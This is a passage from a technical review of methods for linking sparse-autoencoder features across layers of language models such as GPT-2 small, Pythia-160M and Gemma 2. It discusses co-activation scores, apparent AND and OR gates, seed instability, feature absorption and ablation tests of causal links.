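Only the AND gate has a positive score. An analyst could use the existing matrices to rule out the two cases with copies, because a copy has a sufficiency close to 1. But the AND gate and the pair that always coincides have identical necessity, sufficiency and Jaccard scores, so telling them apart requires counting how often the two upstream features fire together.

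That count takes little computation for a short list of candidates, since the program needs only two running totals for each trio of features. Counting every trio would be impractical, because each pair of layers has about 7 trillion of them.

The Estonia example could well be a copy instead of a gate, because one of its upstream features already responds especially to Estonia and the other covers the Baltic region, which includes Estonia. Another pair from the same study seems a more promising example of a gate. Feature 0/22068 responds to redesigning or altering things, 0/24540 to construction and refurbishment, and the downstream feature 1/8399 to the renovation of buildings. The downstream meaning looks like the overlap of two different ideas, though all three descriptions come from GPT-3.5.

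Studies that intervene in the model also give some reason to expect the inputs of an AND gate to differ from each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for AND gates among the components that GPT-2 small uses to predict which of two names should come next in a sentence. Almost every gate combined inputs from components with different functions.

The 0.999 cutoff is also less strict than it seems. A downstream feature active on 100 tokens reaches it only if the upstream feature is active on all 100, but that result is still compatible with a true necessity of about 0.97. A downstream feature active on only three tokens can reach the cutoff through three coincidences. Any search for gates therefore needs a minimum number of active tokens as well as a high score.

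Even the joint count only identifies candidates. Droste and colleagues scored trios of features in Pythia-160M, each with one feature from the residual stream, one from the MLP's output and one downstream. When they removed the MLP feature, the downstream feature changed strongly in only 14.5% of the 262,735 trios that passed their filters.

### Apparent OR gates

Balcells and colleagues used sufficiency to identify OR gates. Feature 0/303 responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and 0/7012 responds to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". Both have a sufficiency of at least 0.999 with 1/17435, which responds to the term "Life". Features 1/1208 and 1/6032, which both respond to current events or states, are similarly linked to 2/4672, which responds to the word "currently".

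High sufficiency means that the downstream feature fires whenever either upstream feature does. In an OR gate, it must also stay inactive when neither fires. Suppose the two "Life" features are active on 100 tokens each and never together, while the downstream feature is active on 10,000 tokens, including all 200 of those. Both sufficiency scores are 1, but the downstream feature is not an OR gate of these two inputs, because neither is active on 98% of the tokens where it fires.

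The number to check is therefore the share of the downstream feature's active tokens on which at least one of the upstream features is active:

$$P(A \text{ or } B \mid D) = \frac{n_{AD} + n_{BD} - n_{ABD}}{n_D}$$

For an OR gate, this should be close to 1. Again, neither upstream feature should account for it alone, because the downstream feature would then just be a copy of that feature.

The existing matrices are more useful for OR gates than for AND gates. The share of the downstream feature's tokens on which at least one of the two upstream features is active can't be higher than the sum of their necessity scores, so a low sum rules out an OR gate. In the "Life" illustration, the scores are 0.01 each, so the share is at most 0.02. A high sum doesn't settle the question, because two upstream features with necessity scores of 0.5 might together cover all of the downstream feature's tokens,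 or they might cover the same half. Distinguishing these cases requires the three-way count $n_{ABD}$.

Balcells and colleagues describe the links as "resembling" AND and OR gates, which is fair wording for evidence based on necessity and sufficiency scores. To show that their examples are actual gates, they would need these joint frequencies and then an intervention to test whether the inputs affect the output.

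### Groups that run through the model

The groups that Balcells and colleagues found with Louvain and Leiden range from simple chains to families of related features. The simple ones often have one feature per layer, all sharing many of their most strongly activating tokens. In the larger ones, several features at the same layer respond to similar words. Examples include:

| Subject | Similarity measure | Algorithm |
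|---|---|---|
| "Evidence", with later features for separate contexts | Necessity | Leiden |
| An important moment | Jaccard | Leiden |
| The programming language C++ | Jaccard | Louvain |
| Operations of various kinds | Sufficiency | Leiden |
| The names "Allen" and "Adams" | Pearson | Louvain |

The best evidence that such groups are meaningful is the similarity of their features' decoder directions, which the algorithms didn't use. In the "evidence", "special" and "important moment" groups, features at the same layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75, far higher than unrelated directions would have. Bricken and colleagues had found similar clusters within a single SAE. But this evidence covers only three groups, which were chosen for display. A random sample of groups, rated by people who didn't know how the algorithm had formed them, would show how many make sense.

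The group that mixes "Allen" with "Adams" shows one way the method fails. The study's online feature browser lists 24 features in the group, the same number as two chains with one feature in each of the 12 layers. If the group is two such chains, the algorithm found two good chains but joined them through a weak link, which maximizing modularity makes more likely in a large graph. Raising the resolution or the link cutoff, which was only 0.1, would be an easy test of this explanation.

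Researchers have since used community detection to organise features within one dictionary. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) linked the 1% of feature pairs with the highest normalised mutual information, a measure of how much knowing whether one feature fired reveals about the other. It then grouped the linked features with the Leiden algorithm and kept the 814 groups with at least four features. Because the study recorded whether a feature fired anywhere in a sample of text, its groups may reflect shared topics more than shared tokens.

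### Exposing wrong explanations

The matrices can also reveal errors in the automatic explanations of features. If two features correlate at 0.99, they respond to almost the same tokens, so explanations that describe different things can't both be right. The "aur" features at layers 3 and 4 were one such case. Balcells and colleagues give two others:

| Upstream feature and explanation | Downstream feature and explanation | Correlation | What the upstream feature responds to |
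|---|---|---|---|
| 0/60, padding or cushioning | 1/7834, objects with flat surfaces, used for writing, gaming or medicine | 0.991 | "pad" and "pads" |
| 0/134, a specific geographical location | 1/24445, the term "ria" in various contexts | 0.992 | "ria" |

In both cases, GPT-3.5 described a meaning, although the feature responds to a string of letters. The "pad" example also shows that the downstream explanation may be wrong, since "objects with flat surfaces" fits writing pads and game pads but misses the simpler pattern. An analyst can use disagreements between explanations to choose which pairs to check, then read the tokens to see which explanation is wrong.

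Explanations of well-matched features usually agree, so a disagreement is informative. Cho and colleagues matched features by decoder direction and scored how similar their explanations were in meaning. In GPT-2 small, the average score was 0.68 for the closest matches and 0.16 for weak ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32. Many of the closest matches were features for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Scott", which are easy to explain correctly. Agreement may be lower for features that depend on context.

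A disagreement between explanations is harder to interpret when the correlation is lower. Feature 0/3075 has the explanation "the surname 'Mul'" and correlates at 0.71 with 1/23866, whose explanation mentions the Indian city of Varanasi. One of the explanations may be wrong, or the two features may overlap on some tokens and differ on others. The check also misses errors that both explanations share, and it can't help with most features, because they have no close match at the next layer.

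Examining groups of features can reveal shared errors in their explanations that comparing two explanations would miss. Jakob Hansen built a similar graph of GPT-2 small from decoder directions and found a large group of features that respond to the previous token. Most of their automatic explanations were wrong, probably because the listed examples highlight the token on which a feature fires rather than the one before it.

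## Missing matches caused by the dictionaries themselves

Some unmatched features in GPT-2 small may reflect differences between the SAEs rather than changes in the model. Even when the residual stream carries a feature forward unchanged, two SAEs may not learn it in the same form.

### Two SAEs for the same layer

The clearest evidence comes from training two SAEs on the same layer, where any difference between their features must be due to the SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

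Paulo and Belrose paired the features one-to-one by decoder direction, then again by encoder direction (the direction in the input that activates a feature). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this test, and 30% did in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

SAE training can reach many different solutions, depending partly on the starting weights. Adding more SAEs to the comparison finds counterparts for more features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its assigned partner in another SAE responds to characters inside longer words.

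The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* applied the same test to SAEs trained on small samples, comparing each with one trained on 500 million tokens:

| Model | Type of SAE | Shared features, 5 million tokens | Shared features, 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 28.9% |
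| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 18.2% |

ReLU SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, as in the earlier training formula, while BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest activations in each batch. Reconstruction was nearly as good with 50 million tokens as with 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features.

These figures describe the effect of data, and different seeds would probably make them lower. Two of the study's three example pairs have the same feature number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely unless both started from the same weights.

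Seed differences probably explain less of the turnover in GPT-2 small than one would expect from Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Bloom's SAEs use ReLU, which gives more stable features across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. It called a feature stable if at least 95% of the SAEs trained with other seeds had a feature whose decoder cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. In a ReLU SAE with 62 active features per token, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. In a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of activations per token (here 64), 52% were stable and 10% were unstable.

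Bloom's dictionaries are 50% larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share fewer features. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE five times and matched 93% of the features between runs.

Seed differences also poorly explain the rise in turnover to about 80% in the later layers. In the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Seeds could explain the rise only if the unstable share in Bloom's SAEs grew with depth.

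The kind of feature gives some indication of whether a missing match is due to chance. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and 39% of their explanations mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. Seed differences are therefore a more likely cause of a missing match for a feature that responds to words beginning with "Tro" than for one that responds to the phrase "no longer". Unstable features also matter less individually, since removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did.

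An unstable feature may still belong to a region of the space that every SAE covers. Two SAEs could describe the same plane with pairs of directions that differ by a 45-degree rotation, so no direction in one pair would have a cosine above 0.71 with either direction in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared with another seed only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 small, the unstable features of different SAEs also spanned similar regions. An analyst can check for this by testing whether several downstream features together predict an upstream feature that none of them matches alone.

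### The same-layer control

A match rate between layers is hard to interpret without the match rate for two SAEs trained on the same layer. Suppose 45% of layer-4 features have a match at layer 5. If two layer-4 SAEs trained with different seeds match on only 50% of their features, the block between the layers may have changed very little. If they match on 95%, the block probably changed about half of the features.

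To measure this, an analyst would train a second SAE for each layer with the same data, dictionary size and sparsity but a new seed. The analyst would then make three comparisons, using the same tokens, similarity measure and cutoff:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, seed A, with layer 4, seed B | Seed |
| Layer 5, seed A, with layer 5, seed B | Seed |
| Layer 4, seed A, with layer 5, seed B | Seed and layer |

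Comparisons between layers also need SAEs trained from different seeds, because a shared seed can make two SAEs more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They think the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on the shared seed.

Dividing a cross-layer rate of 45% by a same-layer rate of 60% would suggest that 75% of features persist, but this assumes that features which SAEs find reliably are no more likely to persist than the rest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared decoder directions across the layers of GPT-2 small and found evidence against this assumption, since stable features were much more likely to have a match at the next layer.

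It is better to calculate the cross-layer rate separately for features that pass the same-layer test. Suppose 600 of 1,000 layer-4 features have a match in the second layer-4 SAE. If 420 of those 600 and 30 of the other 400 have a match at layer 5, the cross-layer rate is 45% overall but 70% among the 600 that pass the same-layer test.

The remaining 180 reproducible features are better candidates for a real change in the model, although the layer-5 SAE may have missed some of them by chance. Training several SAEs at layer 5 would help identify the ones it missed. If a feature has a match in some of these SAEs but not in others, the model probably still represents it at layer 5.

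### Absorption by narrower features

When a feature splits, each part usually has a sensible meaning. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". It also describes a less obvious problem, which it calls absorption, where a general feature stops firing on certain tokens because a narrower feature has taken over its role there.

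Absorption happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The stream on the token "short" contains $s + w$. With a separate feature for each direction, the SAE needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. If the "short" feature's decoder direction points along $s + w$, a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41, and the "starts with S" feature can stay off on that token.

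Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 3/6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where 3/1085 fires instead. To find the direction for "starts with S", they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the residual stream. The decoder direction of 3/1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for 3/6510. But 3/1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating 3/1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Ablating it had no significant effect if they had already removed the probe's direction from the feature.

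To see what absorption does to the similarity scores, suppose a text has 1,000 tokens that start with S, including 200 of the word "short". Layers 4 and 5 each have a general "starts with S" feature, and all activations are equal:

| Absorption | Upstream active | Downstream active | Both | Sufficiency | Necessity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At neither layer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
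| "Short" at layer 4 only | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| "Short" at layer 5 only | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Short" at both layers | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different words, 200 tokens each | 800 | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Absorption at layer 4 alone lowers necessity to 0.80 and leaves sufficiency at 1. The correlation falls below the cutoff of 0.95, so the layer-4 feature is counted as disappearing and the layer-5 feature as appearing, even though the model represents "starts with S" identically at both layers. The scores also resemble those of a generalisation, while absorption at layer 5 alone looks like a specialisation.

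The effect on a narrow downstream feature can be even larger. Without absorption, the general feature at layer 4 would be active on every token that activates a "short" feature at layer 5, so the necessity would be 1. Absorption at layer 4 makes the general feature inactive on all of these tokens, which reduces the necessity to 0.

Absorption is likely if the tokens on which the two general features disagree are nearly all the same word, and a narrow feature fires on exactly those tokens at the layer where the general feature doesn't. In the example, the layer-4 general feature and the layer-4 "short" feature together fire on all 1,000 tokens of the layer-5 general feature. A real specialisation would more often follow a difference in context, such as between court cases and scientific papers.

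Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries but showed no obvious pattern by layer. They stopped measuring at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token.

### Unequal sparsity

Two neighbouring SAEs can also differ in how many features they use per token. Balagansky and colleagues matched features in Gemma 2 by comparing SAE weights, then used a language model to compare the descriptions of the matched features. The model rated almost none of the matches in the first few layers as having the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10.

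Their main explanation was that the early SAEs had very different average numbers of active features: 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4 and 68 at layer 5. When they replaced these SAEs with others that had more similar averages, the matched features approximated the next layer's residual stream much better.

The same mismatch limits matching by co-activation. If one SAE has 141 active features on an average token and the next has 59, one-to-one matching can pair at most 42% of the upstream activations with downstream ones. The rest must go unmatched, even if the model changes nothing between the layers.

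In GPT-2 small, about a third more features are active on an average token at layer 5 than at layer 4. If every layer-5 feature were active on a third more tokens than its layer-4 counterpart, and all activations were equally strong, no pair could have a correlation above $\sqrt{3/4}$, or 0.87, so none would pass the 0.95 test. The real effect is probably smaller, because the extra activations may be weak or belong to only some of the features.

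Unequal sparsity can't fully explain the poor matching in Gemma 2. The averages are fairly even from layer 5 to layer 24, between 68 and 83, but matching remained poor until about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may also respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare. They tested the replacement SAEs by how well those SAEs approximated the stream, so we don't know whether more of the matched features had the same meaning.

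Matching can be poor even when the SAEs at both layers have the same average number of active features. With SAEs of different sparsity at layers 20 and 21, the approximation was best at about 70 active features. Balagansky and colleagues think that SAEs with more than 100 active features include noisy ones that are harder to match.

A sparsity mismatch tends to lower scores in one direction across the whole matrix, whereas absorption affects particular words. For example, if the downstream SAE has more active features, necessity falls for many pairs. An analyst can measure the effect by comparing two SAEs of different sparsities for the same layer. Gemma Scope makes this easy because it includes several such SAEs for each layer.

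### Content left in the reconstruction error

An unmatched feature's direction may also remain in the part of the residual stream that the next layer's SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, using features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature at the next layer.

They ran 10 million tokens through the model and selected the tokens on which a feature reached at least 10% of its maximum activation. For each one, they subtracted the next layer's reconstruction from the actual stream and measured how much of the remaining error pointed along the feature's decoder direction $d$:

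$$p = d \cdot (h_{\ell+1} - \hat{h}_{\ell+1})$$

If the stream still carried the feature and the SAE had missed it, $p$ should rise with the feature's activation. Balcells and colleagues plotted $p$ against activation and saw no evidence of this. They concluded that the features no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because they split or merge with others.

The conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The following table shows what would happen to a feature with an activation of 10 in four cases, ignoring contributions from other features:

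| What happened | Stream along $d$ | Reconstruction along $d$ | Error along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block cancelled the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The direction remains, and the SAE misses most of it | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The direction remains, and other features rebuild it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The block rotated the direction by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balcells and colleagues measured only the last column. Their result is evidence against the second case, but it doesn't distinguish the other three from one another. Measuring both the error and the whole stream along $d$ would identify the third case.

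The selection of features for the test also excluded those that split cleanly, because each part of a clean split has a necessity close to 1. These features still count as having disappeared under the correlation cutoff of 0.95. Merging fits the selection better, because three equally common features that never overlap each have a necessity of only 0.33 with the feature they merge into.

Directions could plausibly rotate between layers. Balcells and colleagues warn that the organisation of the residual stream may change from one layer to the next, and most layer-0 features failed when Cho and colleagues compared their decoder directions with those in layer 1. If the content that the SAE missed had rotated by 73 degrees, the most that comparison allowed, the error test would detect only 29% of it. The test would also miss information that attention had moved to another token.

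A linear probe could find a rotated feature. The analyst would train it to predict the layer-4 feature's activation from the whole layer-5 stream on the same token, without assuming a direction. If the probe succeeded on new text, the layer-5 stream would still contain the information in some form. But success would prove little for a feature that responds to a single word, because the layer-5 stream probably still encodes the word whether or not the model uses it.

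## Testing whether one linked feature affects the other

Two features can fire on the same tokens without either affecting the other if something earlier in the model activates both. Suppose layer 4 has a feature for each day of the week and a general day feature that fires on all seven, and layer 5 has a feature for words that a date is likely to follow. If the date feature fires only on names of days, it can match the general day feature perfectly on every similarity measure. But the block between the layers may compute the date feature from the seven single-day features. The word would then activate the general day feature and the date feature by separate routes, and setting the general day feature to zero would not change the date feature.

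Balcells and colleagues accept that two correlated features could fire through unrelated mechanisms, but think it more plausible that the upstream feature causes the downstream one to fire. This is a reasonable guess when the two features are nearly identical, since the residual stream carries a feature's direction forward unless the block cancels it. It is much less safe for pairs with moderate co-activation scores, whose features may only tend to fire on the same kind of text.

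In general, statistics computed from activations alone can't settle such cases. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a version of this for a feature's effect on the model's output. Two models could agree on all the text an analyst has and still respond differently when an ablation moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on that text. Such directions are common in their experiments, which use at most eleven prompts per group. Activations from ten million tokens probably vary in all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, so the proof doesn't apply directly. But an ablation can still create combinations that never occur in text, such as the word "Tuesday" without the weekday direction.

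In one example, chosen for illustration, the prompt is "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top feature in an activation-based ranking barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports an overlap between co-activation links and the effects of ablation that is about what chance would produce. Kendiukhov ablated features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity, and found that 91–95% of the downstream features that changed were also on a list of features with co-activation links. Kendiukhov concluded that each method validated the other, but the list contained 89–95% of the 4,608 features at each of those layers, so a random selection of features would have overlapped with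 it about as much.

### Effects on other tokens

Counting shared tokens misses effects that attention carries between tokens, such as from a feature on "New" to one on "York" in "New York". An analyst could look for such pairs by counting how often the downstream feature is active one token after the upstream one, or at some other distance. Each distance checked takes one more matrix product per batch. This would work for fixed phrases but not for a pronoun and the name it refers to, which can be any distance apart.

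Ablation doesn't require guessing how many tokens separate the two features' activations. The analyst sets the upstream feature to zero on one token, then records how the downstream features change on that token and all later ones. Regression on a single token, like counting, can miss effects that cross tokens. Guo and colleagues show that a regression using only the activations on a prompt's last token predicts no effect for a feature that never fires there, whatever the feature's real effect.

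Attention can carry an effect in two ways. An attention head can copy part of the feature's direction to another token. The direction can also change which tokens the head takes information from, because the query and key projections that determine this both act on it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) predicts from these projections how the next attention layer will use a feature.

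### Direct and indirect paths

Setting upstream feature $i$ to zero on a token subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream, where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Let $e_j$ be the encoder direction of downstream feature $j$, which is row $j$ of the downstream SAE's encoder weights, and let $p_j$ be the feature's value before the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. On the same token, the ablation changes $p_j$ by

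$$\Delta p_j = -z_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i) \;+\; e_j\cdot\Delta\mathrm{Attn} \;+\; e_j\cdot\Delta\mathrm{MLP}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{MLP}$ are the changes in the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP. The first term is the direct path, through the residual stream alone. It is the upstream activation times the dot product of the upstream decoder direction and the downstream encoder direction. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the same product to connect features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs. The dot product depends only on the weights, so an analyst can compute it once for each pair and multiply it by the activation on any token.

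A large dot product has no effect on tokens where the upstream feature is inactive, so some researchers combine weights with co-activation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that strengthens connections between features that often fire together, but notes that the result then depends on the dataset.

The other two terms are the indirect paths, and measuring them requires running the block again. The MLP also processes the attention layer's output, so $\Delta\mathrm{MLP}$ includes effects that pass through both attention and the MLP. An analyst can separate these from effects that pass through the MLP alone by running the MLP once more with the attention output held at its original value.

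These made-up figures show how three pairs could differ:

| Upstream and downstream feature | Upstream activation | $e_j\cdot d_i$ | Direct change | Change through attention and MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, fear | 8 | 0.9 | −7.2 | −0.3 | −7.5 |
| Fear, French words for fear | 8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| Weekday, date | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair is a causal pass-through link. Removing the upstream feature nearly eliminates the downstream feature's activation, but 96% of the effect passes straight through the residual stream, so the block computes almost nothing new. In the second pair, most of the effect goes through the block, which combines fear with French. Ablation alone gives similar total effects for the two pairs. To look for new computation, an analyst can subtract the direct change from the total and examine the remainder.

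Indirect effects can also work against the direct one. If the MLP normally cancels part of a direction, it has less to cancel once the direction is removed, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect alone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier work on this self-repair, including research that attributes it partly to MLP neurons that cancel directions and partly to layer normalisation.

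The direct path exists only within one token, so any effect on another token must go through attention. However, some papers use "direct effect" more broadly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes effects that pass through a head's OV matrix, the linear map that determines what the head copies.

### The ablation test in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues tested a sample of their links by ablation:

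1. They ran a batch of text through the model and stored the downstream activations, along with the upstream SAE's reconstruction error.
2. They ran the same batch again, encoded the upstream layer's stream with its SAE and set one feature to zero.
3. They decoded the result, added the stored error back and passed the stream on to the next block.
4. They recorded the downstream feature again and took the absolute value of its mean change.

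Adding the error back ensures that the ablation removes only the chosen feature. With $\hat{h}$ as the SAE's reconstruction of the stream $h$, the altered stream is

$$\tilde{h} = (\hat{h} - z_i d_i) + (h - \hat{h}) = h - z_i d_i$$

Without this step, the next block would receive an imperfect reconstruction, and downstream features would change even if the ablated feature had no effect on them.

Each upstream feature needed its own run, because ablating two at once could mix their effects. The researchers therefore tested a sample of feature pairs. They divided each measure's scores into ten equal bins, such as 0.1 to 0.2, and drew ten feature pairs per bin from each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, for a total of 1,100 per measure.

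The mean effect rose with the score for all four measures, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues concluded that the scores are at least weak indicators of causal effects, and that the links they found are often but not always causal. Jaccard similarity may have been the weakest indicator because it gives low scores to pairs of features with very different densities. The "bank" and money features from the worked example have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.37, although the first could be an important cause of the second.

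Pass-through links alone could produce the overall rise. Pairs with the highest Pearson correlations are mostly near-copies, and ablating a feature usually reduces its near-copy through the direct path. The test therefore supports the idea that the residual stream carries features forward, but it doesn't show that the model computes the apparent AND gates or specialised features from their upstream partners.

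How the researchers measured effects also limits the result. They used raw activations, so a change of 1 counts the same for a feature that peaks at 3 as for one that peaks at 60. They drew equal numbers from each pair of layers, which at least stops the larger activations of later layers from dominating particular bins. They also took the absolute value of each change, so a feature that suppresses another looks the same as one that activates it.

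The test also cannot show that low-scoring pairs have no effect on each other. The lowest bin contains nearly all of the 6.6 billion pairs, but the sample included only 110 of them for each measure. If one in a thousand had a strong effect, a random sample of that size would miss them all about 90% of the time. That would be more than six million pairs, far more than the number with correlations above 0.95, and they could easily include links through attention.

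A stronger test would compare the effect of ablating each feature with that of ablating other, equally active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) made this comparison, but measured effects on a model's answers. On one task, ablating nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The low-similarity bins in the GPT-2 test provide a rough baseline, but the researchers didn't match them for activity.

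### Redundant features

Ablating one feature at a time can miss a real cause. If two upstream features can each activate a downstream feature on their own, removing either one may change nothing because the other still activates it. Balcells and colleagues call these "sibling" features and note that both would appear to have no effect in their test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the problem overdetermination and argues that it affects any method that tests causes by removing them one at a time.

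Siblings don't always hide each other, however. It depends on how the model combines them. Suppose features A and B are both active on a token, and the downstream feature D has an activation of 10:

| Upstream features left active | D if contributions add up | D if either is enough | D if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 5 | 10 | 0 |
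| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contributions along the direct path add up, so ablating feature A alone reveals its share. Its effect is hidden only if something in the block saturates, as in an OR gate, or compensates for the loss. Even in an OR gate, two inputs that never fire on the same token can't hide each other's effects. If both inputs are needed, as in an AND gate, ablating either one removes the whole activation, so adding the two effects would count it twice.

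The remedy is to ablate A and B separately and then together. A layer of GPT-2 small has about 302 million pairs of features, too many to test, but co-activation can provide a shortlist. The most likely siblings are active on the same tokens and link to the same downstream feature. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* mentions another approach, removing the known causes first and then looking for components whose ablation does more harm than before.

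The amount of redundancy can also depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues ablated features for single words and measured how far each word fell in the model's ranking of possible next words. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. In comparisons on the same model, features from other SAE families were much less redundant. These experiments measured the model's output, but a test of downstream features could also depend on the choice of SAE.

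Causal links can't be safely combined either. If ablating A changes B and ablating B changes C, ablating A may still leave C unchanged. In Mueller's example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling downhill and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A's effect on B is more likely to carry through to C if every path from A to C goes through B, which is improbable when thousands of features lie between them. As with correlations, the link between A and C has to be tested directly.

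Mueller also shows why it's useful to measure effects on features as well as on the model's output. An earlier study had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but its graph showed no causes for that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the target and found a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The original analysis had missed these links because it kept only features with a large enough effect on the output.

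### Testing three features at a time

In September 2026, Droste and colleagues published a much larger ablation test, in which each candidate link has three features:

- a *state* feature, from the residual stream before a block
- an *update* feature, from the output of the block's MLP
- a *target* feature, from the residual stream after the block

The idea is that the existing state and the MLP's update together produce the target. The main experiment used layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, with an SAE of 33,024 features for each of the three positions.

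The researchers ran 20 million tokens through the model and stored the 64 most active features per token from each SAE. They also encoded the stream with and without the MLP's output, to measure how much the MLP changed each target. On each token, they ranked possible triples by the product of the state's activation, the update's activation and the change in the target, and kept only the strongest. They then ranked the resulting 199 million candidates by the interaction score described earlier for AND gates. After removing triples with too little data and pruning further, they had 262,735.

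They then tested every remaining triple on 4 million tokens. Wherever the state and update features were both active, they removed the update feature from the MLP's output and measured the change in the target. They called an effect strong if the average change was at least two of the target's standard deviations. The results were compared with the cosine similarity of the features' decoder directions, a cheaper matching method that needs no text:

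| Result | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Triples with a strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong triples with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong triples with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

One cosine compares the target with the state, and the other compares it with the update. In Pythia, 70% of triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 between update and target had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. But only 6% of the triples with a strong effect had a cosine that high.

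The Gemma result is weaker, partly because the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. Choosing the same number of triples by the cosine between update and target would have found 68% of the strong ones, compared with 14% for the cosine between state and target.

These figures show only what cosine similarity misses. Co-activation may miss causal triples too, but the researchers selected the candidates by joint activity, so triples whose features rarely fire together had little chance of being tested. They also didn't check how many of the strong triples a simple pairwise co-activation score would have found.

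The main test is also narrower than the idea behind it, because it ablates only the update feature. That feature is part of the MLP's output, which the model adds directly to the stream that the target's SAE encodes. Its effect on the target, before the SAE selects its active features, is therefore exactly its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction and the target's encoder direction. Cosine similarity may sometimes fail because it compares two decoder directions, while the target's encoder direction determines whether the target fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that some SAE features in small artificial models had almost exactly the right decoder direction but never fired when the corresponding concept was present.

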